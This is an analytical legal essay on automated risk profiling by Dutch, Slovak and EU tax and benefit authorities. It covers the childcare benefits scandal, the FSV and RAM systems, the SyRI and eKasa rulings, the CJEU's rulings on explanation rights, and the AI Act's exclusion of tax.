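The official knew that the computer had ranked this family among the riskiest, but not why. Withholding the reason might have kept the official from looking only for the suspected error, but it also meant that the official had to check the whole application and the parents had to prove all of it. An official who knew that the distance to the childcare centre looked odd could have asked about it and closed the file.

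Selection also affected families before anyone had found a mistake. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that selection could delay the advance payment, usually along with a request for documents. Amnesty International describes the immediate effect as a suspension of benefits. Parents who asked which documents were missing or what was wrong with them often got no answer. The model was not the reason for this silence, because an official who rejects a document knows which one it is.

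### Why small mistakes ruined families

The largest debts came from a repayment rule that had nothing to do with the model. If a parent had not signed the childcare contract or had paid too little of their share of the costs, the authority could reclaim the entire benefit.

Suppose a low-income family has childcare costs of €10,000. The state refunded up to 96% of such costs, so the family receives €9,600 and has to pay the remaining €400, but it pays only €300. Under a proportional rule, the family would be entitled to 96% of the €9,900 actually paid, or €9,504, and would have to repay €96. The authority's rule required it to repay the full €9,600.

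Officials could label a parent a fraudster however small the error was. If that parent also had to repay more than €3,000, the authority by default added a finding of intent or gross negligence, without checking what the parent had known. That finding ruled out paying in instalments, so the family in the example could owe €9,600 at once over a shortfall of €100. Amnesty International adds that the authority's fraud work had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave the authority a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

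Many cases began with investigations of whole groups. A team called CAF looked for people who organised benefit fraud, often through childcare agencies. It acted on tips, for example that childminders' hours did not add up or that several parents' accounts had been accessed from one IP address. Staff then collected data, including nationality, on everyone connected with the tip. After an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. The tax authority said it did not use the model to choose CAF cases, although the team sometimes looked up parents' risk scores. In a 2017 report on 232 families, the National Ombudsman concluded that the authority had been disproportionately harsh.

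The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019. Before then, a parent could know exactly why the authority wanted the money, appeal on time and still lose all of it.

The model helped determine which families' mistakes the authority found, and the repayment rule set how much those families owed. If the authority had selected applications for review at random, a family that was €100 short would have faced the same debt, but fewer of those families would have been poor, single-parent or foreign.

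By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. More than 60,000 had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023. The redress work was still going on in January 2026, when the finance ministry had a state secretary for redress and benefits.

### The fraud register and project 1043

The authority's fraud register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), covered taxpayers as well as people on benefits. From November 2013 until February 2020, staff used it to record tips, suspicions and requests for information about people. One large source of entries was project 1043, named after the code that marked income tax returns for intensive checks. Analysts picked these returns as they came in, and until early 2018 the authority routinely added the taxpayers concerned to FSV.

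The authority later hired the consultants PwC to find out how the analysts had made their selections. PwC could not reconstruct the reasons behind about 102,000 entries, because the authority had not kept its selection rules and had output files only for 2019. PwC found manuals that based fraud risk partly on nationality and age, and one with an instruction to treat regular gifts to mosques as a risk. Another document described the typical offender as a young man on a low income, often of foreign origin. PwC could not establish whether analysts had applied any of this.

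A person on the blacklist would have seen only a letter asking for receipts. The letter would have looked the same whether a computer had flagged an unusual deduction or an analyst had objected to a donation to a mosque. People who did not know they were listed could not ask the authority to correct the entry, or connect the request to a suspicion recorded years earlier.

In 2021 the authority wrote to more than 240,000 people to say that they had been listed in FSV and that it was examining whether this had harmed them. It did not write to some others because it thought telling them would hamper its supervision or investigations.

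The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €3.7 million in April 2022, including €1 million for running the register without a legal basis (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). The government conceded in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023) that the tax authority should never have used the register. One drawback of shutting it down was that the tax authority almost stopped using fraud tips, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has since noted.

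### The Risk Analysis Model

The Risk Analysis Model, or RAM, was older than the childcare model and worked more like a search tool. From 1998 to May 2018, staff used it to select people or businesses by any criteria they chose and export the results to a spreadsheet. It held tax and benefit records, debts, nationalities, gifts to religious institutions and criminal records. It also counted how often someone appeared in FSV, so an FSV entry could affect how the tax authority treated that person in its other work.

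In July 2025 the data protection authority estimated that staff had made about half a million selections with RAM. It concluded that some were discriminatory, because staff had selected people by nationality and nobody had produced an objective justification. The tax authority had never reported the system to the data protection authority, although the law required it to, and had kept no systematic record of what happened to the people selected.

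Ministerie van Financiën's *Risico Analyse Model (RAM) bij de Belastingdienst* (2026) examined whether RAM had cost anyone money. It reviewed 14 surviving spreadsheets that staff had compiled by nationality, ten of which listed Bulgarians. The spreadsheets named 57,304 people, and the tax authority had changed the income tax returns of 3,751 of them. For all but 13 of these 3,751 people, reviewers found a tax reason for the check, such as a deduction above a threshold. The state secretary concluded that unequal treatment in income tax checks was unlikely, though he could not rule it out, and that there was no ground for redress.

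This review examined only the 3,751 people whose returns the tax authority had changed. It left out the other 53,553, who may include honest people questioned because of their nationality, and so could not detect the most important harm. The data protection authority similarly objected, in comments the ministry printed in the same letter, that listing or questioning someone without an objective justification is discrimination even if they lose nothing by it. It also pointed out that the spreadsheets represented less than 0.25% of all selections. By then a new search had found about 5,900 more.

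### When an unlawful selection cancels a correct tax bill

On 10 December 2021, the Dutch Supreme Court addressed how such selections affect tax bills. A woman had deducted alimony and medical costs from her 2014 income. The inspector asked for evidence and allowed only part of the deduction, and a court of appeal agreed. She first complained about project 1043 and FSV at the Supreme Court, because most of the information about them had come out after the appeal judgment. The Supreme Court cannot investigate new facts, so it rejected her case. It noted that she could ask the appeal court to reopen its judgment, and set out principles for her and others in her position.

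*Risicoselectie en verwerking persoonsgegevens; in uitzonderlijke gevallen gevolgen voor aanslag*, by the tax lawyer Perdaems (2021), explains that how the authority has handled someone's data does not normally affect its right to check their return. The exception is a check that results from a criterion that violates the taxpayer's fundamental rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against for their origin, sexual orientation or religion. A court may then find the check so improper that the authority cannot use anything it found. In that case, the inspector cannot correct the return on those points, even if the correction is accurate.

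Breaking privacy law is not enough to invalidate a tax assessment. If the authority put someone in FSV unlawfully but calculated the tax correctly, the person still owes the tax and has to claim damages separately. The court's advocate general, who advises it on cases, had argued that the privacy breach could itself make the selection unlawful, and the assessment with it.

The remedy is unusual because of the burden of proof. Courts often respond to improper investigations by excluding the evidence, but that would not help a taxpayer who has to prove a deduction and has no receipts. The principles help only because they take away the inspector's power to make the correction. They were written for deductions and other items that the taxpayer has to prove, and the court left open what happens when the inspector has the burden.

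A hypothetical man with Dutch and Turkish nationality deducts €4,000 in medical costs but has receipts for only €1,000. At a tax rate of 37%, correcting the €3,000 overclaim would cost him €1,110.

| Why the authority checked him | Costs he can prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| His Turkish nationality, with no valid justification | €1,000 | A court may cancel the correction, so he avoids paying €1,110 that he owed |
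| His deduction exceeded a set threshold | €1,000 | He pays €1,110 |
| The threshold, but he was also in FSV in breach of privacy law | €1,000 | He pays €1,110 and can claim damages separately |
| His Turkish nationality, with no valid justification | €4,000 | There is no correction to cancel |

In the first case he gains from his own overclaim, which looks unfair to people who filed honestly. The fairer comparison is with a man who has only Dutch nationality and made the same overclaim, but kept the €1,110 because nobody checked him. Cancelling the correction puts the two men in the same position and gives the authority a reason not to select people this way.

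The last row is a more serious weakness, because the rule does nothing for an honest person who suffered the same discrimination. The court also did not settle what happens when a threshold flags thousands of returns and an analyst then uses nationality to choose among them.

### Using the rule without knowing the reason

The man in the first row wins only if he can distinguish his case from the one in the second row, and both cases began with the same request for receipts. The Supreme Court requires him to give reasons for claiming that the authority selected him by a discriminatory criterion. The inspector has to give the relevant data to him and the court only after he has done so.

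Several people failed at this point in early 2022. One woman had a letter confirming that the authority had processed her data for 2017 under project 1043. The inspector told the court that it had checked her return because she had left out some income and claimed high medical costs. The court held that the letter alone did not support a claim of discrimination and upheld her assessment.

The inspector might not have been able to answer her fully anyway. Belastingdienst's *Wat als er in een procedure vragen zijn over FSV 1043 selectie* (2022), an internal instruction for staff handling disputes, explains that these staff cannot look in FSV themselves. The authority had closed off the register in 2020, and only a few employees could open it, for limited purposes. If a judge asked about an entry, the inspector had to request an adjournment and find an employee with access. Staff could tell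 a taxpayer why the authority had picked a return, but if the reason would reveal its strategy for checks, they had to ask for secrecy instead.

Taxpayers had a better chance of proving discrimination once they could point to specific evidence. In April 2022, lawyers advising the finance ministry thought a taxpayer could meet the requirement by naming, for example, a second nationality and a matching risk factor from PwC's findings. If the inspector then could not show a neutral reason, the lawyers expected a court to assume discrimination and probably cancel the correction. The missing records would then count against the authority. The letters taxpayers received contained none of this information, which came out through parliamentary questions and a consultant's report.

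For many, the information also came too late. Taxpayers have five years after the end of a tax year to ask the authority to reduce an assessment that is too high. For a 2014 return, that period ended on 31 December 2019, two months before the authority shut down FSV and more than a year before it began writing to the people in it. The ministry's lawyers suggested not applying the limit strictly in these cases. The government later announced that it would itself cancel corrections where the selection had violated a fundamental right and, in some cases, where it could not rule out a violation. Those taxpayers would not have to prove why the authority had picked them.

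## SyRI and eKasa, two rulings that required risk systems to be open to checking

A Dutch taxpayer who wanted a court to cancel a discriminatory correction had to show why the authority had picked that return. Civil society groups in the Netherlands and members of parliament in Slovakia instead challenged the laws behind two risk systems, so they did not have to prove what a system had done to any particular person. Both courts found that the laws gave nobody an adequate way to check the systems.

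### How SyRI worked

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) linked Dutch government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. The Minister of Social Affairs and Employment ran it at the request of a group of agencies, which could include municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and two bodies that pay benefits. The law let them supply 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts, pensions and whether someone had to take a civic integration course.

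Agencies used the method before it had a specific basis in law. In a project launched in 2005, they used water consumption figures to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis from January 2014. The Hague District Court (2020) knew of five projects since then, and the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts".

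In each project, the agencies sent their files to a processing body, which replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and ran the combined data through a risk model. According to the state, the model gave points for each indicator, with more for less likely circumstances, and a total below a fixed cut-off produced no hit. The processor restored the names behind the hits and passed the data to an analysis unit at the labour inspectorate. Staff there looked for false alarms and decided who was worth investigating. The minister then sent the agencies a risk report on each of those people.

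The state gave the example of someone who receives social assistance as a single person and a healthcare allowance as part of a married couple. Those records contradict each other, so an investigator has something definite to ask about. An example from the parliamentary papers is weaker. A person who has several lock-up garages and registers several vehicles in a short time could be running an undeclared car trade or could have an expensive hobby.

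A risk report did not change anyone's benefits or tax bill, and an agency could not use it as the only basis for a sanction. But it could stay in a register for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it. The law did not require anyone to notify the person, only to announce in the Government Gazette that a project was starting. People could ask whether the register held a report on them, but they would first have had to suspect that it did.

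The state kept the model and its indicators secret on the ground that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour.

### The judgment of 5 February 2020

Four organisations brought the successful claim. Two writers had sued alongside them, but the court turned them away because they had not shown a concrete link between their lives and SyRI's data. Few people could have shown such a link, since the system notified nobody.

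The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Article 8(2) allows state interference that has a proper basis in law, serves one of several listed aims and is necessary in a democratic society. Necessity requires a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion.

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so The Hague District Court began by assessing how serious the interference was. The claimants described a self-learning system that trawled through everyone's data, while the state described a comparison of existing facts using a "simple decision tree". The court could not verify the state's description because the state had not disclosed the model or any other information that would allow an objective check. Relying on what ministers had told parliament, it assumed that SyRI did not yet use deep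 learning, though the law allowed for it. It also found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even without changing their legal position.

The court did not decide whether the SyRI law was clear and foreseeable enough to be a proper legal basis. It accepted the law's aim as legitimate because fighting fraud protected the country's economic wellbeing, and the claimants had not disputed the state's loss figures, which included €153 million in social security fraud. The state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked.

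The law failed on the fair balance. From paragraph 6.87 onwards, the court set out what it did not disclose:

- which objective facts could justify the conclusion that someone posed a higher risk;
- how the risk model worked and what type of algorithm it used;
- how the inspectorate analysed the hits;
- how anyone had validated the model and verified its indicators.

Without this information, nobody outside the system could check how the decision tree was made. The court found it hard to see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, or how people who had no report could know that the agencies had used their data properly. It also could not assess whether the safeguards against discrimination were sufficient. The staff who removed false alarms did not solve this, because their method was secret too.

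In paragraph 6.106, the court also found that no independent body reviewed the whole combination of files before the minister approved it. Each agency judged only whether a project needed the files that agency held. A municipality might reasonably supply addresses and the tax authority incomes, but neither would have assessed the detailed picture of a household that these gave when combined with a dozen other files. A steering group advised the minister, but its advice was not binding and its members represented organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

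The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. It left in place a separate provision that let the same agencies exchange data. It also refused to order the state to disclose the risk models used in two projects. The claimants could seek them through an administrative procedure, and the unlawfulness of the legislation did not by itself oblige the state to hand them over.

The court decided the case on Article 8, so it did not rule on whether SyRI breached specific provisions of the GDPR, including Article 22. It also left open the claimants' arguments under Articles 6 and 13 of the Convention, the rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy, which someone fighting an actual accusation would most want to use.

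### Not a tax-authority system, and not a ruling on opaque AI

The minister was responsible for SyRI, and the tax authority was one of several agencies that could request a project, supply data and receive reports. Several papers misdescribe the case. Kuźniacki, for example, calls SyRI a system that the Dutch tax authorities used for risk profiling.

Kuźniacki also treats SyRI and the childcare benefits risk model as one system, though the latter did belong to the tax authority and give points for nationality. The Hague court did not find that SyRI selected people by nationality. It saw a risk that the system would make biased links, for example to an immigrant background, but could not test this because it had not seen the indicators.

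His use of the judgment against "non-explainable AI systems", for which he cites paragraphs 6.87 and 6.106, is also a problem. Paragraph 6.87 does deal with missing information about indicators, but 6.106 deals with independent review of the data and does not mention the algorithm. According to the state, SyRI added up points, so an official with the list of indicators could have explained any hit. The problem was that outsiders could not see the list. Under this judgment, a tax authority would therefore gain little by replacing a neural network with an interpretable model if it kept that model from everyone who might check it.

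The SyRI judgment does not forbid risk profiling. The state cited earlier rulings in which the Netherlands' highest social security court had allowed agencies to link files to choose cases for inspection. The Hague court distinguished those rulings because the agencies involved had exchanged limited data and used profiles based on objective criteria.

### Slovakia's online cash registers

eKasa is Slovakia's system of online cash registers, which send each receipt to the tax authority's central database in real time. The government introduced it to reduce VAT losses, since a seller cannot easily leave a sale out of the accounts once the authority has the receipt. The data include the seller's tax number, the goods or services, the quantity, the price, the VAT, and the time and place of sale. If a customer presented an identifier, such as a loyalty card number, the register had to send that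 as well.

Taken together, the receipts show when a shop opens, how many tills it runs, how many customers it has and how its prices change over the year. The authority planned to keep them for ten years and combined them with other databases to give businesses risk scores, which its staff used in inspection work. It told the judges that it had taken no special measures to protect the eKasa data and had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, the study that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing.

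Thirty-three members of parliament challenged parts of the law in 2019. Slovakia's Constitutional Court (Ústavný súd Slovenskej republiky), in *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2021), struck down the collection of customer identifiers. The authorities had no current use for these, only plans, such as an online customer area. The court rejected the rest of the motion, so businesses still had to send their receipts and tax numbers. It did not decide whether the state collected too much data overall, because the members of parliament had not challenged the other items on the receipt.

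The court ruled on risk scores in its reasoning, not in its formal order. The judges held that when the state automatically assesses people using data it collects about everyone, it interferes with their right to control information about themselves, even if nothing happens to them afterwards. Only parliament can authorise this, after a public debate. The cash register law did not mention risk scoring, and the judges held that such a "silent law" could not authorise it. They also expected officials to often accept scores with little or no critical correction.

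The eKasa ruling warned against an impersonal state whose decisions are inexplicable and unreviewable (*nepreskúmateľné*), with nobody responsible for them. English accounts often quote the second word as "unexplained". That wording appears in the machine translation published with *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*, and Kuźniacki quotes it in support of explainable AI. The judges wanted decisions that someone could explain and that someone else could check.

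### The safeguards that the Slovak court required

The judges told parliament what a law on automated assessment would need. The criteria, models and linked databases must be up to date, reliable and free of discrimination, and the law must secure this in several ways:

- People must be able to learn that an automated system assesses them, how far it does so and what follows from it. A public register or an individual notice could tell them.
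- Where the GDPR requires an impact assessment, it must cover human rights in general, record which steps people and machines perform, and describe how the authority tested the data and models.
- An independent body must check the system's quality, components and errors, both before the authority introduces it and while it is in use. It could use audits, statistics and reviews of sample decisions, and it must look more deeply at more complex systems.
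- Officials must know the system's weak spots, and the authority must keep records of its use.
- Individuals must have an effective and accessible way to defend themselves against the system's flaws and errors, under an independent supervisor.
- A public authority or a court must be able to order corrections and, as a last resort, order the tax authority to stop using the system in its problematic form.

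General data protection law was enough for the tax authority's ordinary use of sellers' receipts, but the judges held that it was not enough for risk scoring. That law relies on individuals to enforce their own rights, and the judges did not think individuals should have to keep correcting the administration's systematic errors through their own cases.

Kuźniacki and Hadwick's *(Non)Natural Born Killers of XAI in Tax Law* summarises the safeguards as transparency, auditing and explainability. The court's headings were transparency, individual protection and collective supervision. Parliament may choose how to protect individuals, and its options include access to the logic of a decision, a right of appeal and the correction of inputs or criteria.

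### What the rulings would do for the grocer

Neither court saw the risk model in its case. In the Netherlands, a detailed law governed SyRI, but the state kept the model secret, so the judges could not test the state's assurances. In the Slovak eKasa case, no law authorised the scoring at all, so the judges did not need to know how it worked. Both rulings therefore concern what legislation must provide so that someone can check a risk system.

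If the tax authority scoring the grocer had to meet the Slovak requirements, the owner could learn that an automated system had helped choose the return. An independent inspector could pull the files of 100 shops that scored high because they took little cash, and might find that 90 of them had declared everything. That finding, which the owner could never have shown from one shop's records, would be a strong reason to order the authority to change the indicator.

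The owner might still learn nothing about the reasons for the shop's score. If parliament chose the correction of inputs as the individual safeguard, the owner could have a wrong figure changed, but the low cash share was accurate. The SyRI court counted people's inability to defend themselves as a point against the legislation, but it said the law needed either insight into the model or other safeguards to make up for the lack of it. A state could therefore try to comply through strong independent review without giving individuals reasons.

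Notice alone can help people challenge profiling in court. *Rechtsbescherming tegen bestuurlijke gegevensverwerkingen* (Çapkurt, 2024) compares the childcare benefits scandal with other areas of Dutch social security. The tax authority did not tell parents that it was profiling them, so they could not challenge the profiling and the courts had no chance to limit it. Other benefit agencies were usually more open about profiling, and people went to court, where judges set limits.

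### The objection that disclosure helps evaders

The Hague District Court would not accept the Dutch state's assurance that its model was sound, nor did it accept secrecy as an excuse for the lack of other safeguards. But it did not make the state publish the model, and it did not reject the state's argument that people who knew the indicators could adjust their behaviour. That argument might justify withholding a cut-off from the public, but it is a poor reason for withholding it from an independent inspector, who would not be using it to evade tax.

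None of the submissions reported in the Slovak ruling raises the objection. The judges came closest to it when they discussed systems bought from private suppliers. They held that intellectual property, trade secrets and system security cannot justify refusing effective access to necessary information. They did not say whether an exact audit threshold counts as necessary, so a tax authority could still argue that it does not.

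Kuźniacki and Hadwick cite France and Belgium as evidence that openness does no harm. French rules list the government databases, court records and websites from which the tax authority takes data, and describe several of its AI tools. Belgian rules name some AI tools and their purposes. These examples show that a legislature can publish a good deal about such a system, but they are weak evidence against the state's objection, because a shop owner cannot learn from a list of data sources how much cash to declare.

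## Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the European right to an explanation

A state might satisfy both the SyRI and eKasa rulings without telling the grocer anything about the shop's own score. EU data protection law gives individuals a more direct claim, because they can ask the organisation responsible to explain an important decision that a machine has made about them. A dispute over a cheap phone contract in Vienna has settled much of what the explanation must contain, though not how far the right applies to tax.

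### A phone contract for €10 a month

A customer known as CK wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated credit check by a company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), recounts her attempts to find out why.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic of the check. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what she already had. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score. That decision was final, but the company added nothing to its answer. The city council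 of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the company had done enough.

CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert listed the personal data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

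There was good reason to check the information CK had received, because it indicated that her credit was excellent, yet the operator had rejected her as unable to afford €10 a month. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of the information on the expert's list Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to disclose under EU law.

### What the explanation must contain

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when the person has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask whether an organisation makes such decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information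 about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of those decisions.

Neither Article 15(1)(h) nor Article 22 of the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase appears only in recital 71, in the preamble, and lawyers had argued for years over whether the right existed. On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that it does. Article 22 lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and the court reasoned that they cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. Article 15(1)(h) therefore entitles them to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them.

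The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula alone is not enough, and neither is a description of every step, because most people could not follow either. The organisation also can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse. The judges suggested that it could, for example, tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

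If the tax authority gave the grocer its model's formula and weights, the grocer would have a complete account of the model but probably wouldn't know what to do with it. From a counterfactual explanation, the grocer would learn that a cash share of at least 10% would have lowered the risk score from 38% to 12%, and that filing on time would have lowered it to 18%. The grocer would then know to send in the evidence of the burglary.

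But it is harder to check whether a short explanation is true. The CJEU did not give CK a right to the full algorithm, and a counterfactual computed from the wrong model would look just as convincing as a correct one. The judges addressed part of this problem by ruling that if the credit profile sent to the operator differed from the one the company had shown CK, she could ask for the real profile and the company had to explain how it had produced it. The company could send other people's scores, which the expert wanted for comparison, to a court or the data protection authority instead of to her.

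### When a score is already the decision

These rights apply only when a decision is solely automated, so a credit agency can argue that it only supplies a score and that someone else decides. The German credit agency SCHUFA made this argument after a bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors and their weights.

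The CJEU rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. It held that Article 22 applies only where there is a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost every case where the score was too low. Because the bank relied so heavily on the score, the CJEU held that calculating it was itself an automated decision.

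The judges also worried about a gap in protection that could leave a customer with no explanation from either the agency or the bank. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it normally did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a solely automated decision is unlawful even if the person never objects, unless an exception applies.

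### How far this reaches into tax

Article 22 of the GDPR covers fraud penalties that a tax authority issues with no human involvement. If Michigan's MiDAS or Australia's Robodebt had operated in the EU, a law would have had to authorise their automatic findings and provide safeguards. This would have applied even though their calculations were simple, because Article 22 is not limited to learned models.

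Selection is less certain because an official is usually involved between the score and any tax bill. Suppose the grocer's model puts 1,000 shops above its cut-off. If officers audit 970 of them and rarely look beyond the number, the score determines who gets an audit about as firmly as SCHUFA's score determined who got a loan. If they read the returns and audit only 400, the officers do most of the choosing. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. A taxpayer would need similar facts about how officers use their scores, and the tax authority holds the records of that use.

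An audit must also affect the person significantly. A refused loan leaves the customer without the money, whereas an audit may end with no change to the tax bill. But an audit takes the owner's time and money, and the Hague court found the effect of a SyRI report significant, though under the European Convention on Human Rights rather than the GDPR. The argument for a significant effect is much stronger when a score alone holds up a refund that the owner needs to pay suppliers.

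The authority could also argue that the bank in SCHUFA could not explain the score because another organisation had calculated it, while a tax office calculates the score and acts on it itself. This is a real difference, but a similar gap in explanation can still arise, because no later decision has to explain why the authority chose the shop. Legal advice in the Netherlands has applied Article 22 to tax selection.

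Even where Article 22 applies, a state can authorise automated decisions by law, and Recital 71 lists monitoring fraud and tax evasion among the permitted purposes. Article 22 expressly provides the rights to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision only for decisions based on a contract or consent. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must include these rights too. The law must also require suitable statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. A statute that only allowed the tax authority to use automated risk scores would therefore not meet these requirements.

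### Trade secrecy and tax secrecy

Dun & Bradstreet's last defence was trade secrecy. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that this rule conflicted with the GDPR, because a state cannot decide in advance whether access or secrecy should prevail in every case. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

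EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. A tax authority's own audit criteria would not easily meet this definition, since the authority sells nothing. A model bought from a software company could meet it more easily. The authority would then have to let a judge or regulator examine the claim, even if its contract with the supplier promised confidentiality.

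Tax secrecy is a different barrier. It covers two kinds of information, and the first is other taxpayers' data. The 30% cash benchmark comes from the returns of nearby shops, and if there are only two such shops, their figures would reveal a competitor's takings. The CJEU's procedure suits this problem well because a judge could see the returns while the grocer receives an average or an anonymous list.

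The other kind is the authority's enforcement methods. Here Article 23 of the GDPR gives the state a stronger position. It lets legislation restrict most of the rights discussed above to protect important public interests, expressly including taxation. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must respect the essence of people's rights. Where relevant, the law must specify the purpose, scope and safeguards against abuse, and require that people be told of the restriction unless this would defeat its purpose. The CJEU had no reason to apply the taxation ground in a case about a credit agency, so it did not decide how far a tax office may keep its criteria secret.

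The authority might want to keep the rule secret because a dishonest neighbour could exploit it. The neighbour takes €140,000 by card and €60,000 in cash but declares only €7,000 of the cash, which puts the shop in the grocer's position. If the neighbour learns that a cash share under 10% adds points, they can declare €15,600 in cash next year, just over 10% of the new total, and avoid the points. They would still hide €44,400 in sales and, at a VAT rate of 20%, evade €8,880.

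This justifies withholding the 10% cut-off, but the authority could still tell the grocer that the cash share looked low for that kind of shop, since most evaders could guess that much. A law that let the authority withhold exact thresholds, subject to a judge's review, would therefore be easier to defend than one that denied every taxpayer any explanation. A blanket denial would resemble the Austrian rule that the CJEU rejected, although a state could argue that Article 23 gives it more room to protect tax collection than to protect a company's secrets.

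### What a company can see before a VAT decision

The GDPR protects people, not companies as such. If the grocer trades under their own name, they can use it to ask for an explanation of their score. If they move the shop into a limited company, the company can't, even though the same person still works there. This matters a great deal for VAT because so many of the businesses that pay it are companies.

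Companies can instead rely on the rights of defence. In *Glencore Agriculture Hungary* (2019), the CJEU applied them to a grain trader that had deducted VAT paid to its suppliers. The Hungarian tax authority concluded that the suppliers had committed VAT fraud and that the company knew or should have known about it. The authority demanded about €6 million in tax, plus a fine and a late-payment penalty, and about €400,000 more in a second decision.

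The authority had established the fraud in earlier proceedings against the suppliers, in which Glencore had no part. It treated those findings as binding and gave Glencore only a summary of the parts it had selected. The company could not see the full reports, the decisions or the documents behind them. Glencore therefore had to answer a fraud accusation without knowing what the authority had left out.

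The CJEU accepted that a tax authority may stick to its earlier findings, since this treats the same facts consistently, but only under three conditions:

- The authority must disclose the evidence on which it intends to base its decision, and the taxpayer must be able to challenge the earlier findings.
- The taxpayer must be able to see that evidence during the tax procedure, together with other material that could help the defence, unless a public interest justifies a restriction.
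- A court must be able to check how the authority obtained and used the evidence, and whether the decisive findings about the suppliers were sound.

Access to the file only once the case reaches court is too late, because the taxpayer must be able to correct a mistake before the authority decides. The authority does not have to open its whole file. It may withhold material to protect business secrets, other people's privacy or a criminal investigation, but it must then consider giving partial access. A court that has no power to check the evidence must disregard that evidence and annul any decision that has no other basis.

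For the grocer, this could be more useful than an explanation of the score. The 30% cash benchmark behind the €53,000 estimate is part of the evidence for the VAT bill. Whether or not the shop is a company, its owner can ask which kinds of shop the authority compared, how many it compared and which year the data came from. If half of them were late-night kiosks, the estimate looks weak. A letter that gave only the 30% figure would resemble the summary that Glencore received.

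The risk score is harder to obtain this way. The authority used it to choose the shop and will say that the assessment does not rest on it. The owner would have to argue that the score could help the defence, which might work in a case like Glencore's. If the authority's model had rated a supplier as low-risk after combining millions of invoices, the buyer could reasonably ask how it should have spotted the fraud from a few deliveries of grain. The Glencore judgment did not concern software, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to a model's output.

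The GDPR can apply to scores for income tax as well as VAT, whereas the rights of defence apply only where a case has a link to EU law.

### Why the AI Act mostly leaves tax out

Annex III of the AI Act lists "high-risk" systems by purpose, including certain uses in law enforcement. Under Recital 59, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax or customs authorities do not belong in the law enforcement category, and Annex III has no separate entry for tax. An ordinary audit-selection model therefore falls outside Annex III, no matter how opaque it is or how many people it affects.

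The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, so adding a human reviewer does not take it off the high-risk list. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, real human involvement can remove the protection entirely.

The list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The draft includes software that only flags applications for possible fraud and leaves the decision to a caseworker, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Dutch tax authority's childcare model would very likely have been covered, since the draft names family benefits and childcare. The draft excludes tax remission, even though remission may also support people financially.

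| What the AI system does | High-risk under the draft's approach? |
|---|---|
| Flags childcare benefit applications for a fraud check | Yes, even if a tax authority runs it |
| Selects tax returns for an ordinary compliance check | No |
| Decides who receives a tax remission | No, because a remission is not a benefit as such |
| Profiles people to find suspects in a criminal tax investigation | Yes |

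So a parent could get more protection when claiming a childcare benefit than when deducting the same childcare costs from taxable income, although the same office might check both with similar software.

The scheme is also weak on penalties. The draft excludes both administrative offences and checks "not punitive in nature" from the law-enforcement category. But it also refers to the European Court of Human Rights' criteria for a criminal charge, which the small VAT surcharge in *Jussila* met. A model designed to find returns that deserve a surcharge could therefore be administrative under one part of the guidance and criminal under another.

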